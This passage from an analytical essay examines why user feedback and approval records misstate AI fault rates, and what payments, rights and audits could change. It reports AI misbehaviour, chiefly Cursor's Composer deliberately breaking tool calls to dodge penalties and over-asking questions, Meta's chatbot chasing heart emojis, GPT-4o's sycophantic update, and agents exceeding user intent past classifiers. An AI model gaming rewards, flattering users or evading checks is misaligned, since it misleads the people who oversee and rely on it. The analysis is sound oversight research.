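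A fall in reports is hard to interpret. If reports of a fault drop from ten to five, the fault may have become half as common, or users may have become half as willing to report it. Some users may have switched to a rival system, saved an instruction that avoids the problem, or given up because nobody answered their last report.

A drop in reports can make even a real repair look better than it is. If the vendor eliminates the obvious fault, reports fall by 98%, but the number of faulty sessions falls by only two thirds. If the vendor instead trains the tool to finish every letter, and the tool does so by making up the missing half, the 200 obvious faults become subtle ones. Expected reports then fall from 10.2 to 0.6, although the number of faults stays the same.

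### What an approval is worth

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or send a message, and the software stores the answer. A stored approval doesn't prove that the person checked the action, because they may have clicked without reading.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are bad. Reviewers examine 20% of the actions, catch 90% of the bad ones they examine, and approve everything else. They examine 20 of the 100 bad actions and stop 18, so they approve the other 82. The error rate among approved actions is 82 in 9,982, or about 0.82%, which is hardly better than the 1% without review.

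| | Bad actions proposed | Share examined | Bad actions stopped | Approval rate | Error rate among approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty review | 100 | 20% | 18 | 99.82% | 0.82% |
| Full review | 100 | 100% | 90 | 99.10% | 0.10% |
| Full review of a better agent | 20 | 100% | 18 | 99.82% | 0.02% |

The first and last rows show the same record of 18 refusals and 9,982 approvals, but errors are 41 times as common among the approved actions in the first row. (The table assumes that reviewers never refuse a good action.) Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell whether the agent is good or the reviewer is inattentive.

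How carefully reviewers check actions depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a check takes half a minute, the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, and each check has a 0.9% chance of stopping a bad action. Each check then costs 50 cents, so it is worthwhile for the reviewer only if a bad action would cost them more than about $56. If a bad action would cost the reviewer $20 and a client $1,000, the reviewer has no selfish reason to check, even though each check would save the client $9 on average.

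Approvals may become less informative as agents improve, because reviewers have less reason to check reliable agents. If only 0.1% of an agent's actions are bad, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost the reviewer more than about $560.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic warns that people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also accept 93% of requests if that many were harmless.

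More detailed figures, from late 2025 and early 2026, appear in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did this more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

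Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Either way, the counts depend on who is using the product. If an equal number of beginners joined a group of experienced users, the average interruption rate would fall from 9% to 7% with no change in the agent. This could easily happen, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

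People sometimes interrupt an agent that has made no mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In 7%, they had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

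People also supervise complex work less. Among agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Deployment records therefore include human checks least often for the most complex work, where mistakes may be hardest to find.

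A second measure can help explain a fall in corrections. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved than that the staff stopped paying attention. But Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, so the second measure isn't fully independent.

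Corrections also determine which mistakes a vendor can use to test its safeguards. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human approver with an AI classifier. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test can't measure how often the classifier misses dangerous actions that people also miss.

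### Why feedback is vague

Users who do respond often give feedback that is of little use to the vendor. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users and identified four barriers to good feedback. They based these on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers in a cooperative conversation should be relevant, truthful and clear and should give the right amount of information. In each case, a failure by the AI leads to a poor response from the user. The last column of the table is an inference about what a vendor would find in its logs.

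| Barrier | What happens | What the vendor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | The AI loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts again | Two short chats without a complaint |
| Verifiability | The AI makes unsupported claims, and the user doesn't check them | An answer the user seems to have accepted |
| Communication | The AI doesn't ask what the user means, and the user can't explain what is wrong | A repeated request |
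| Informativeness | The AI gives too much or too little, and the user replies without detail | A complaint such as "wrong" |

The researchers tested whether better design would help by building FeedbackGPT, a chatbot that lets users comment on particular sentences, compare versions and get help wording their feedback. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

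| Feedback from users | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Is clearly worded | 78% | 85% (could be chance) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

FeedbackGPT's users supplied much more information, but they didn't rate their results or their own productivity significantly higher. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. A vendor could learn a lot from collecting such comments, but the users typed more than twice as much for little noticeable benefit. Study participants may accept that, but busy users at work probably won't.

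The options on a feedback form also affect what a vendor can count. When Frik and colleagues tested a form with eight ready-made categories, most people either weren't sure they could choose more than one or wrongly assumed they couldn't. Some took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment. People also disagreed about whether they were rating one answer or the whole feature. A low count for a category such as bias may therefore mean only that users didn't know when to choose it.

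### How noisy is feedback as a training signal?

Estimates of how much feedback ordinary conversations contain differ widely. The earlier figure was fewer than 4%, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and found feedback in 30 of the users' 34 second messages. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the paper counted rephrased requests as feedback and every conversation in its sample had at least one follow-up.

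The amount of feedback counted also depends on the method used to find it. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the feedback in conversations they had already labelled by hand. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback. A larger model would probably do better, but a vendor that searches its logs automatically needs to know how much its software misses.

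Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for answering when it should have refused. When they trained a model on improved answers that took users' complaints into account, it did better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which argued that feedback is useful but the usual tests hide its value. They asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without the user's feedback. Some faults came from real conversations, and they planted others, for example by deleting an essential condition from a database command.

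| Share of faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, stronger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults, weaker model | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations, stronger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, weaker model | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge that didn't see the feedback then compared the two answers in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the fault. On the real conversations, it preferred the repaired answer only 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. Many AI developers use such judges to measure improvement, so a vendor could discard useful corrections because its judge doesn't detect what they fixed. In the lawyer's case, a judge trained before 2025 might well prefer the letter that cites the repealed rule.

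The evidence is stronger for planted faults than for real conversations. Human checkers mostly agreed with the automatic measure of whether an answer had fixed a planted fault, but on real conversations they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Still, Liu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. In one comparison, answers rewritten after a complaint beat fresh answers 48% of the time when the judge was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't.

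Don-Yehiya and colleagues also roughly measured how many corrections are general. They used an AI model to classify whether each piece of critical feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified 48% as general. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The rest of the feedback was mostly personal, as when somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A vendor that trained on all the feedback could give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

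### What is missing when businesses keep their data

Because vendors usually don't train on business customers' conversations, most of the conversations they learn from come from individuals. Suppose individuals account for 80% of sessions and businesses for 20%, and a fault occurs in 1% of individuals' sessions and 4% of businesses'. The true rate is 1.6%, but a vendor that sees only individuals' sessions measures 1%. If it then halves the fault rate for individuals and changes nothing for businesses, it will measure a 50% improvement, although the true rate will have fallen by only a quarter, to 1.2%.

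The difference could also go the other way, since companies may check the output more carefully or give the system easier tasks. The vendor can't know which way it goes without data from both groups.

A ban on training doesn't always stop a vendor from measuring how businesses use its models. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, using a tool designed to protect privacy. But Anthropic saw each action separately and couldn't reliably group them into sessions. It also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether anyone at the customer's company later reviewed the result. The customer may have that information but has little reason to share it.

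Outside researchers depend even more on who agreed to share. WildChat users received free access to a model in return for their conversations. Another public collection, LMSYS, comes from a website where people compare models. Liu and colleagues found that praise tended to follow unusually good requests in WildChat but poor ones in LMSYS, many of them from people trying to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers who treated praise as a sign of quality would therefore draw different conclusions from the two collections.

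### When the record becomes a target

The distortions described so far come from people. Once a vendor trains a model on its deployment record, the model can also distort that record by learning to make it look good without doing good work. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

Cursor's programming model, Composer, twice learned to exploit the way it was rewarded. Composer acts by making tool calls (requests in a fixed format), and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward.

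Suppose, as a simplification, that a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and a broken call scores 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, Composer would lose 0.4 points on average by trying, so it would score better by making a broken call.

Breaking tool calls on hard tasks would also distort the data. Suppose Composer gets 60 easy tasks, with a 90% success rate, and 40 hard ones, with a 30% success rate. If it tries them all, it succeeds at 66. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task, it succeeds at only 54, but Cursor discards the hard tasks and measures a 90% success rate. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

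The second episode was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good programmer asks when a request is ambiguous, but this reward favoured asking even when the request was clear. Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and adjusted the reward. Without that adjustment, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

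*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn the heart emojis that people can put on its messages. The researchers chose hearts because users who gave them were more likely to return in their second week, so the measure suited Meta as well as its users.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. In a live test, the model trained most strongly to earn hearts got 28% more of them than the ordinary model, which would be about 13 per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests. With too much of this training, the model began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The program that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to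 refusals.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to release in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is unknown exactly how much the votes contributed.

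Before its release, the update looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. It later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial users are happy.

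A user's vote records whether they liked the answer at the time. Somebody who gets praise for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up and lose money months later, but the vote stays positive. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people get tired of, but may not help with flattery that keeps them coming back. Meta had chosen hearts because they correlated with users returning.

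Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. The argument is good for code that doesn't run, but weaker for flattery, because the users in OpenAI's trial liked the flawed model. It is weaker still for errors nobody notices, such as a repealed rule. Even at Cursor, it was monitoring the editing rate that revealed the unnecessary questions.

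Feedback may improve as agents take on longer tasks. Cursor expects people to respond less often but to judge a finished result instead of a single edit. People would then be more likely to notice when an agent had not done the work, though a vendor would have fewer judgements to learn from.

### Users who try to steer the model

People can also distort a record on purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how a company combines their answers can gain by misreporting their preferences. Some of the praise in LMSYS looks strategic, because people used it to encourage a model to do harmful things.

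Suppose five law firms tell a vendor how cautious its tool should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the vendor uses the average, which is 5. The firm that wants 7 can say 10 and raise the average to 5.6. If the vendor instead uses the median, or middle answer, the result stays at 5 and the firm gains nothing by exaggerating.

Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a model learns from people's comparisons of answers, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make it almost useless to the group as a whole. The rater exaggerates a preference about something that nobody, including the rater, cares about, to shift the result on something that matters.

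A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, such a rule may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or a fifth with five raters. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule either follows one fixed person's wishes or chooses between two fixed options.

The proposed rule is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses cautiously where the data are uncertain. Under additional assumptions, the resulting model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But a median can't correct for people who never respond, such as an employee who keeps her knowledge to herself. It also gives little weight to a small group badly harmed by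 a fault.

Payments can encourage honesty too, even when nobody can check the truth directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) mentions two older approaches, one of which pays reviewers when their answers agree. This is simple, but if nearly all letters are fine, two reviewers can collect every payment by approving every letter without reading it.

Under the other, the Bayesian truth serum, each reviewer gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Answers earn more when they are more common than the reviewers predicted. Suppose 30% of lawyers say that a letter cites outdated law, but the average prediction across all the lawyers was 10%. That answer earns ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1 points. The other 70% say the letter is fine, against a prediction of 90%, so their answer earns ln(0.70/0.90), or about −0.25. A lawyer who spots a rare fault is then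 less tempted to go along with the majority.

The method needs many people to judge the same letter, but often only one person sees a fault in everyday use. The lawyers can also all judge honestly and still be wrong if none of them knows that the law has changed.

### What a record needs in order to show a misbehaviour rate

A fault rate is the number of faults divided by the number of sessions or actions in which the fault could have occurred. Without the second number, a rise in court decisions about invented citations could mean that lawyers' tools are getting worse or just that more lawyers use them.

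The vendor or customer also has to audit randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anyone complained. In the first example, an audit of 500 of the 10,000 sessions would find five with the subtle fault on average, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2.3%. With 2,000 sessions and 20 cases, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%. The larger audit would cost $100,000 at the $50 per letter assumed earlier for a legal expert, so a vendor might prefer to count user reports, which it gets for free.

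Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 1% of good sessions, an audit of 2,000 will produce about 20 false alarms, as many as the real cases of the subtle fault. A second reviewer should therefore check each suspected case. With a reliable estimate, the vendor can tell whether a later fall in reports means that faults have become rarer or that fewer users are reporting them.

Auditors also need each session's context, including the tool's instructions and permissions, the model version, and whether the session was a test. For approvals, it helps to know whether the reviewer opened the proposed change and how long it was open.

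Finally, the record has to include what people did about each fault. Suppose the drafting tool sends ten unapproved emails in 10,000 sessions, a rate of 0.1%. Half of the firms then block its access to email, and the number falls to five. The overall rate has halved, but it is still 0.1% in the 5,000 sessions where the tool can send email. Unless the record includes the blocks, the vendor could take credit for an improvement that its customers made by restricting the tool.

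## Payments, rights and duties that could change the incentives

An audit can show a vendor how many faults its users leave unreported, but it doesn't give those users a reason to report them. Governments and employers face a similar problem when firms train too few workers, and they have tried subsidies, levies, exams and contracts that make it expensive for workers to leave. Each has a rough counterpart for corrections, and most of these counterparts change one term of the earlier model: the rebate (r), the share of a lesson that carries over when a user changes vendors (m), the chance that the vendor learns the lesson (φ), or the effort and disclosure a report requires of its author (c and d).

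### Paying for useful corrections

The most direct remedy is for the vendor to raise r. Existing rebates mostly reward volume, but online marketplaces have tried both paying for any feedback and paying for informative feedback.

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses an experiment in which Airbnb paid guests for any review, good or bad. Airbnb randomly split about 655,000 listings without reviews into two groups and sent a reminder to guests who hadn't posted a review about eight days after leaving. In one group, the reminder offered a $25 coupon. The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%. The average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41, so the coupon prompted reviews from some guests who had mediocre stays and wouldn't otherwise have posted one.

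However, complaints didn't fall, revenue didn't measurably change, and the paid reviews tracked the quality of stays less closely than unpaid ones. About two thirds of the reviews Airbnb paid for would have arrived anyway. Raising r also achieves little if φ stays low, and Airbnb made little use of the extra ratings. It showed stars only once a listing had three reviews, and it rounded the average to the nearest half star, so one more rating rarely changed what the next guest saw.

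Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, has let sellers pay for informative feedback since March 2012. A seller could offer a small rebate, such as half a yuan, and Taobao's software decided who earned it based on each comment's length and content, regardless of whether the comment was positive or negative. In *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016) studied nearly 7 million purchases and found that the rebates led to more detailed comments but not more positive ones.

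Items also sold about 30% better with a rebate, apparently because buyers took the offer as a sign that the seller expected good reviews. An AI vendor that paid for criticism might attract customers for the same reason. But sellers chose when to offer rebates, so other things they did at the time could explain part of the increase. Software that rewards detail also can't verify that the detail is true.

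Paying only for confirmed reports doesn't keep out junk. In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Stenberg (2026) describes the reward scheme at curl, a free data-transfer program he founded that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Between April 2019 and January 2026, the scheme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed security flaws. In the early years, more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025, that share fell below 5% as people submitted plausible but false reports written by AI, so the curl team had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real flaw.

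A false report earned no reward but cost almost nothing to write. A report with a 3% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $30 on average, so submitting it is profitable if an AI system writes it for a dollar.

Stenberg ended the payments. According to LWN, he thought on 4 February 2026 that this might not make much difference. Reports then fell sharply for a few weeks. They later rose to more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, even though curl still paid nothing. The reports were also much better than before, probably because the AI tools had improved.

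When AI makes flaws easy to find, rewards do less to attract reports, and checking the reports becomes the bottleneck. Stenberg now spends almost all his working days checking them. A vendor in that position would probably gain more by hiring people to read reports, which raises φ, than by offering bigger rewards.

A vendor could also ask for a $40 deposit and return it only if the report is real. The 3% gamble would then lose about $10 on average, while a careful reporter would risk little. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments are complicated and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

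### Treating data as labour

Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that supplying useful data is work and that companies should pay for it. One of their examples is a person who corrects an AI translation while using it. Companies now coax such people into giving feedback for free, or pay outsiders who know less about the text.

One objection is that a single correction is worth very little. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that extra data eventually add little to a task a system has already learned, but they expect them to make harder tasks possible. They also suggest estimating statistically how a model's answers would change if it had learned from one more example.

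Even a perfect estimate wouldn't guarantee payment. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox", in which a buyer has to examine data to judge them, but can copy them once it has examined them. For example, once a vendor has read the lawyer's correction that an email is now enough under section 574b, it can use the correction without paying.

How low a vendor with few competitors can push the price depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage increase in work when pay rises by 1%. A single buyer that pays everybody the same rate earns most by paying this fraction of what the work is worth to it:

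ε / (1 + ε)

In the earlier example of a vendor buying explanations from lawyers, the elasticity was 1, so the vendor paid half the value. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would pay only a third. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite elasticities well below 1 for small online jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and estimate even lower ones for people whom Microsoft rewards with loyalty points for using its search engine.

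A low elasticity also weakens the case for using payment to get more corrections. If people respond so little to money, a higher rebate mostly goes to those who would have helped anyway. That may be fairer, but the vendor won't learn much more.

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl propose a union for people who supply data, which would bargain over pay, certify the quality of members' data and help members develop their skills. The union could route members' accounts through its own platform and cut off access during a strike, so that nobody could secretly keep working. A strike would also be a boycott, because the people who supply the data are also users of the company receiving it.

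A union of the lawyers in the example could refuse any rebate below $8. The vendor would then gain an average of $1.60 per lawyer instead of $2.50, which is still better than no deal, and the share of lawyers who explain their errors would rise from 50% to 80%. *Data Unions*, a note in the California Law Review, proposes elected organisations that would also negotiate how platforms may use the data, which might matter more to lawyers than an $8 rebate.

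Dai and colleagues show that an intermediary that bargains for all contributors and pays each person according to their contribution can remove both the low price and the penalty for original work. Their result assumes that the intermediary knows what every contribution is worth, which is hard to measure. Real data unions are still at an early stage, and they would have weak bargaining power where thousands of non-members can supply the same correction.

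The form of payment matters too. OpenAI pays the publisher News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that such deals make it harder for the seller to leave, because it builds its systems around the buyer's product. A rebate in free tokens could also make it harder for a customer that shares corrections to leave.

### What customers can take with them

Portability raises m, so a customer has more reason to teach a system it may later leave. The vendor pays for the export and loses some of its power to raise prices. The European Union's Data Act, whose text EUR-Lex publishes, gives customers of many cloud services several rights:

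- A vendor can't require more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch.
- The customer must have at least 30 days to retrieve its data after the switching period.
- The vendor can't charge for switching from 12 January 2027, although early termination penalties don't count as switching charges.
- Where no common standard exists for the service, the vendor must export the data in a machine-readable format on request.

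The data include the customer's inputs and the service's outputs, but not the vendor's trade secrets or intellectual property. The law firm could therefore probably take its instructions, the AI's rejected drafts and any corrected versions stored with the vendor. Saved memory probably qualifies too, because the firm's use helped create it. The weights of a private fine-tuned model probably don't, so the firm would still have to fine-tune another model.

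The Act doesn't cover every AI product. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that it probably applies to models that businesses rent through an API, because those businesses are in effect buying computing power. A consumer chatbot is probably outside it. The lawyer's drafting tool may also be outside it if the firm only buys drafts and can't configure the system that produces them. A product built mostly for one customer is exempt from the ban on switching charges, even though that customer may find it hardest to leave.

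Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can get a machine-readable copy of personal data they provided to a company, if the company processes the data by automated means under a contract or with their consent. Somebody with a personal chatbot account can take their conversations and corrections elsewhere. The law firm can't use this right for its own data, because data-protection law gives rights to people rather than firms, and a lawyer who changes jobs can't use it to take confidential client files.

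These rules may change. EU member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, set out in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many vendors already rely on this argument, but its legality is disputed. The European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027. If the change becomes law, vendors will have less reason to offer individuals a rebate in return for permission.

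The wider package is also likely to weaken employees' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights at work. An employee might need the same kind of access to show how much she had taught her employer's AI system.

Portability does little to encourage sharing, because the firm still has no reason to explain its corrections to the vendor. It may even reduce reporting, since a customer that can easily switch vendors may leave without complaining.

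### Contracts that restrict the trainee

Employers sometimes protect their investment in training by limiting what workers can do afterwards. A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a rival for a time, and a repayment clause requires a worker who leaves early to repay the cost of training.

Non-competes and training repayment contracts both seem to work for employers. Evan Starr compared American states in 2019 and found that, in jobs where non-competes are common, average enforcement was associated with 14% more training but 4% lower hourly pay than no enforcement. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks found in 2017 that repayment contracts at a large trucking company reduced quitting after training. But such clauses can trap workers in bad jobs or make them repay more than the training cost.

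User corrections train a model rather than a worker, so the nearest equivalent to a non-compete is the clause in law firms' contracts with vendors that bans training. This ban can waste more because it can keep a lesson from a million users, while a non-compete keeps one worker out of one job at a time.

The firm could reduce the waste by letting the vendor use its general lessons after a year, when they would give rivals little advantage. This wouldn't work for confidential facts, which would still be harmful to disclose then.

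A repayment clause could protect a customer whose vendor withdraws a model. If a firm spends $20,000 on private training that it expects to use for four years, and the vendor closes the service after one year, the vendor would refund $15,000. The vendor would probably charge more in advance to cover that risk, and only large customers could negotiate such a clause.

### Sharing the cost across an industry

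A training levy collects money from all the employers in an industry or country and spends it on training, so firms that poach workers help pay to train them. An error pool could spread the cost of corrections in the same way. Its members would pay a fee, experts would check each submitted correction, and every member's AI tools could load the confirmed lessons as text.

Suppose 1,000 law firms form a pool that pays $20 for each useful correction and $30 for an expert to check each submission. If one submission in five is useful, each useful correction costs $170 in total, or 17 cents per firm. Even at curl's worst rate of about one in twenty, it would cost $620, or 62 cents per firm. Without a pool, each firm would spend $3 working out the change to section 574b.

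The pool raises r and the chance that a lesson reaches other users, without relying on the vendor. But each firm would rather read the corrections without paying. An outside pool called the Internet Bug Bounty funded curl's rewards for years, yet Stenberg is still asking companies that use curl to help pay for its upkeep. A compulsory fee would solve this if the pool spends the money well.

Britain's apprenticeship levy is a discouraging precedent. Since 2017, employers with an annual pay bill above £3 million have paid 0.5% of the excess, and those in England can claim the money back for approved apprenticeships. Apprenticeship starts in England fell by almost a quarter, from 494,900 in the last academic year before the levy to 375,800 in the first year after it. Stricter rules on what counted as an apprenticeship contributed to the fall. Employers also shifted money towards higher-level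 courses, often for existing staff. An error pool could go wrong in the same way if firms submitted whatever corrections were easiest to claim for.

The German apprenticeship system is a better example in one respect, because an outside exam tests whether the training worked. An error pool could turn its confirmed corrections into a test and publish how each vendor's new model performs. Vendors would then have a reason to fix known faults, which would raise φ. The pool would have to keep some questions secret, or vendors could train their models on the answers.

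Law firms would still withhold lessons that give them an advantage over rivals, so a pool is most useful for facts that everyone will eventually learn, such as a change in the law.

### Reports that stay out of training

Reporting misbehaviour can let a vendor train on a client's conversation. The vendor could instead promise to use the report only to investigate the fault, fix it and test the repair, and then to delete the conversation. Such a promise would lower d.

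In the earlier example, reporting the unapproved emails cost the lawyer and her firm $700, including $500 from disclosure, but the vendor could gain at most $500. If separate handling reduced the disclosure cost to $100, a payment of $300 would cover their remaining costs. The vendor could still refuse if it feared the legal consequences of knowing about the fault.

If fixing the fault requires further training, engineers could invent a case with the same fault, such as a tool that emails a supplier without permission, and leave out the tenant's letter. The lawyer can't see whether the vendor keeps its promise, but an outside auditor could check that reported conversations never enter the training data.

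Reporters also need an answer, because silence suggests that φ is zero. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive offers a possible standard. It gives workers who report breaches of certain EU laws confidentiality, protection from retaliation, an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of AI Act breaches. The unapproved email probably didn't breach the Act, but a vendor could offer similar terms voluntarily.

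Under Stenberg's requirements for curl's reporting system, reports start private and the team can discuss them with the reporter. Once the team has dealt with them, curl publishes them all, including the false ones, so outsiders can see what the team did. A law firm couldn't let a vendor publish a client's letter, but the vendor could publish a short description of the fault and say whether it had fixed it.

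### Records and audits

Once the AI Act's postponed rules apply, vendors and customers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. They will bear the cost and probably pass some of it on in their prices. Because the logs are mandatory, they will be a more reliable record of what a system did than voluntary reports, but they usually won't show why a user rejected its work.

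Companies may also comply only on paper. From 1990, Australia required all but small employers to spend at least 1% of their payroll on training, later 1.5%, or pay the difference to the government. Employers had to prove how much they had spent but didn't have to show that anybody had learned anything, and critics complained about paperwork and courses of little value. The government suspended the scheme in 1994 and later abolished it. A rule that a person must approve every AI action could similarly fill the logs with careless approvals.

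Requiring audits of randomly chosen sessions, with published results, would be better. Auditors chosen and paid by the vendor have a reason to be lenient, so a regulator could assign them and charge vendors for the audits. The regulator would also have to limit who sees confidential sessions, or customers would move their most sensitive work elsewhere.

### How the remedies compare

The payment results above come from shoppers, travellers and security researchers, and nobody has tested most of these remedies on AI corrections. The entries in this table are therefore mainly predictions from the model.

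| Remedy | Correcting | Sharing with the vendor | Reporting misbehaviour | Quality of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for any feedback | Slightly more | More, with little detail | Little change | Worse if junk arrives |
| Payment for useful corrections | More | More | More for common faults | Better if experts check |
| Data union | More if members respond to pay | More after a deal, less during a strike | Depends on the deal | Better if the union certifies quality |
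| Portable memory | More | Little change | May fall as customers leave | Histories split between vendors |
| Ban on training | More for private use | Much less | Less, unless reports are exempt | Vendor sees less |
| Error pool funded by a levy | Less duplicated work | More, through the pool | More for common faults | Better if experts check |
| Separate, confidential reports | Little change | Little change | More | More detail on serious faults |
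| Mandatory records and audits | Little change | More logs, few reasons | Little change | Better, unless firms only tick boxes |

### Why payment for improvement misses rare harm

A vendor that pays for whatever improves its product most will tend to neglect rare faults, even very harmful ones. For example, a drafting tool might have two faults over a million sessions. One wastes $2 of a lawyer's time in 1% of sessions, for a total of $20,000. The other sends a confidential file to the opposing side in ten sessions and does $50,000 of harm each time, for a total of $500,000. As before, a report has a one in fifty chance of leading to a repair, and the vendor captures half of its customers' gain.

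| | Common nuisance | Rare disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a report to society | $400 | $10,000 |
| Share of the harm that falls on the vendor's customers | 100% | 10% |
| Vendor's gain from a report | $200 | $500 |
| Vendor's expected cost of knowing | $0 | $400 |
| Most the vendor would pay | $200 | $100 |

The vendor would pay twice as much for a report of the nuisance as for a report of the disclosure, although the disclosure report is worth 25 times as much to society. If the vendor paid only for measured improvements, it might pay nothing for the disclosure report. In a test with 100,000 sessions in each group, fixing the nuisance would prevent about 1,000 cases, while fixing the disclosure would prevent about one, which the vendor couldn't distinguish from chance.

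Random audits have the same weakness. An audit of 2,000 sessions has a 2% chance of including one of these disclosures. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 sessions, which would cost $15 million at $50 each. Detecting harm this rare therefore depends on reports from people who see it.

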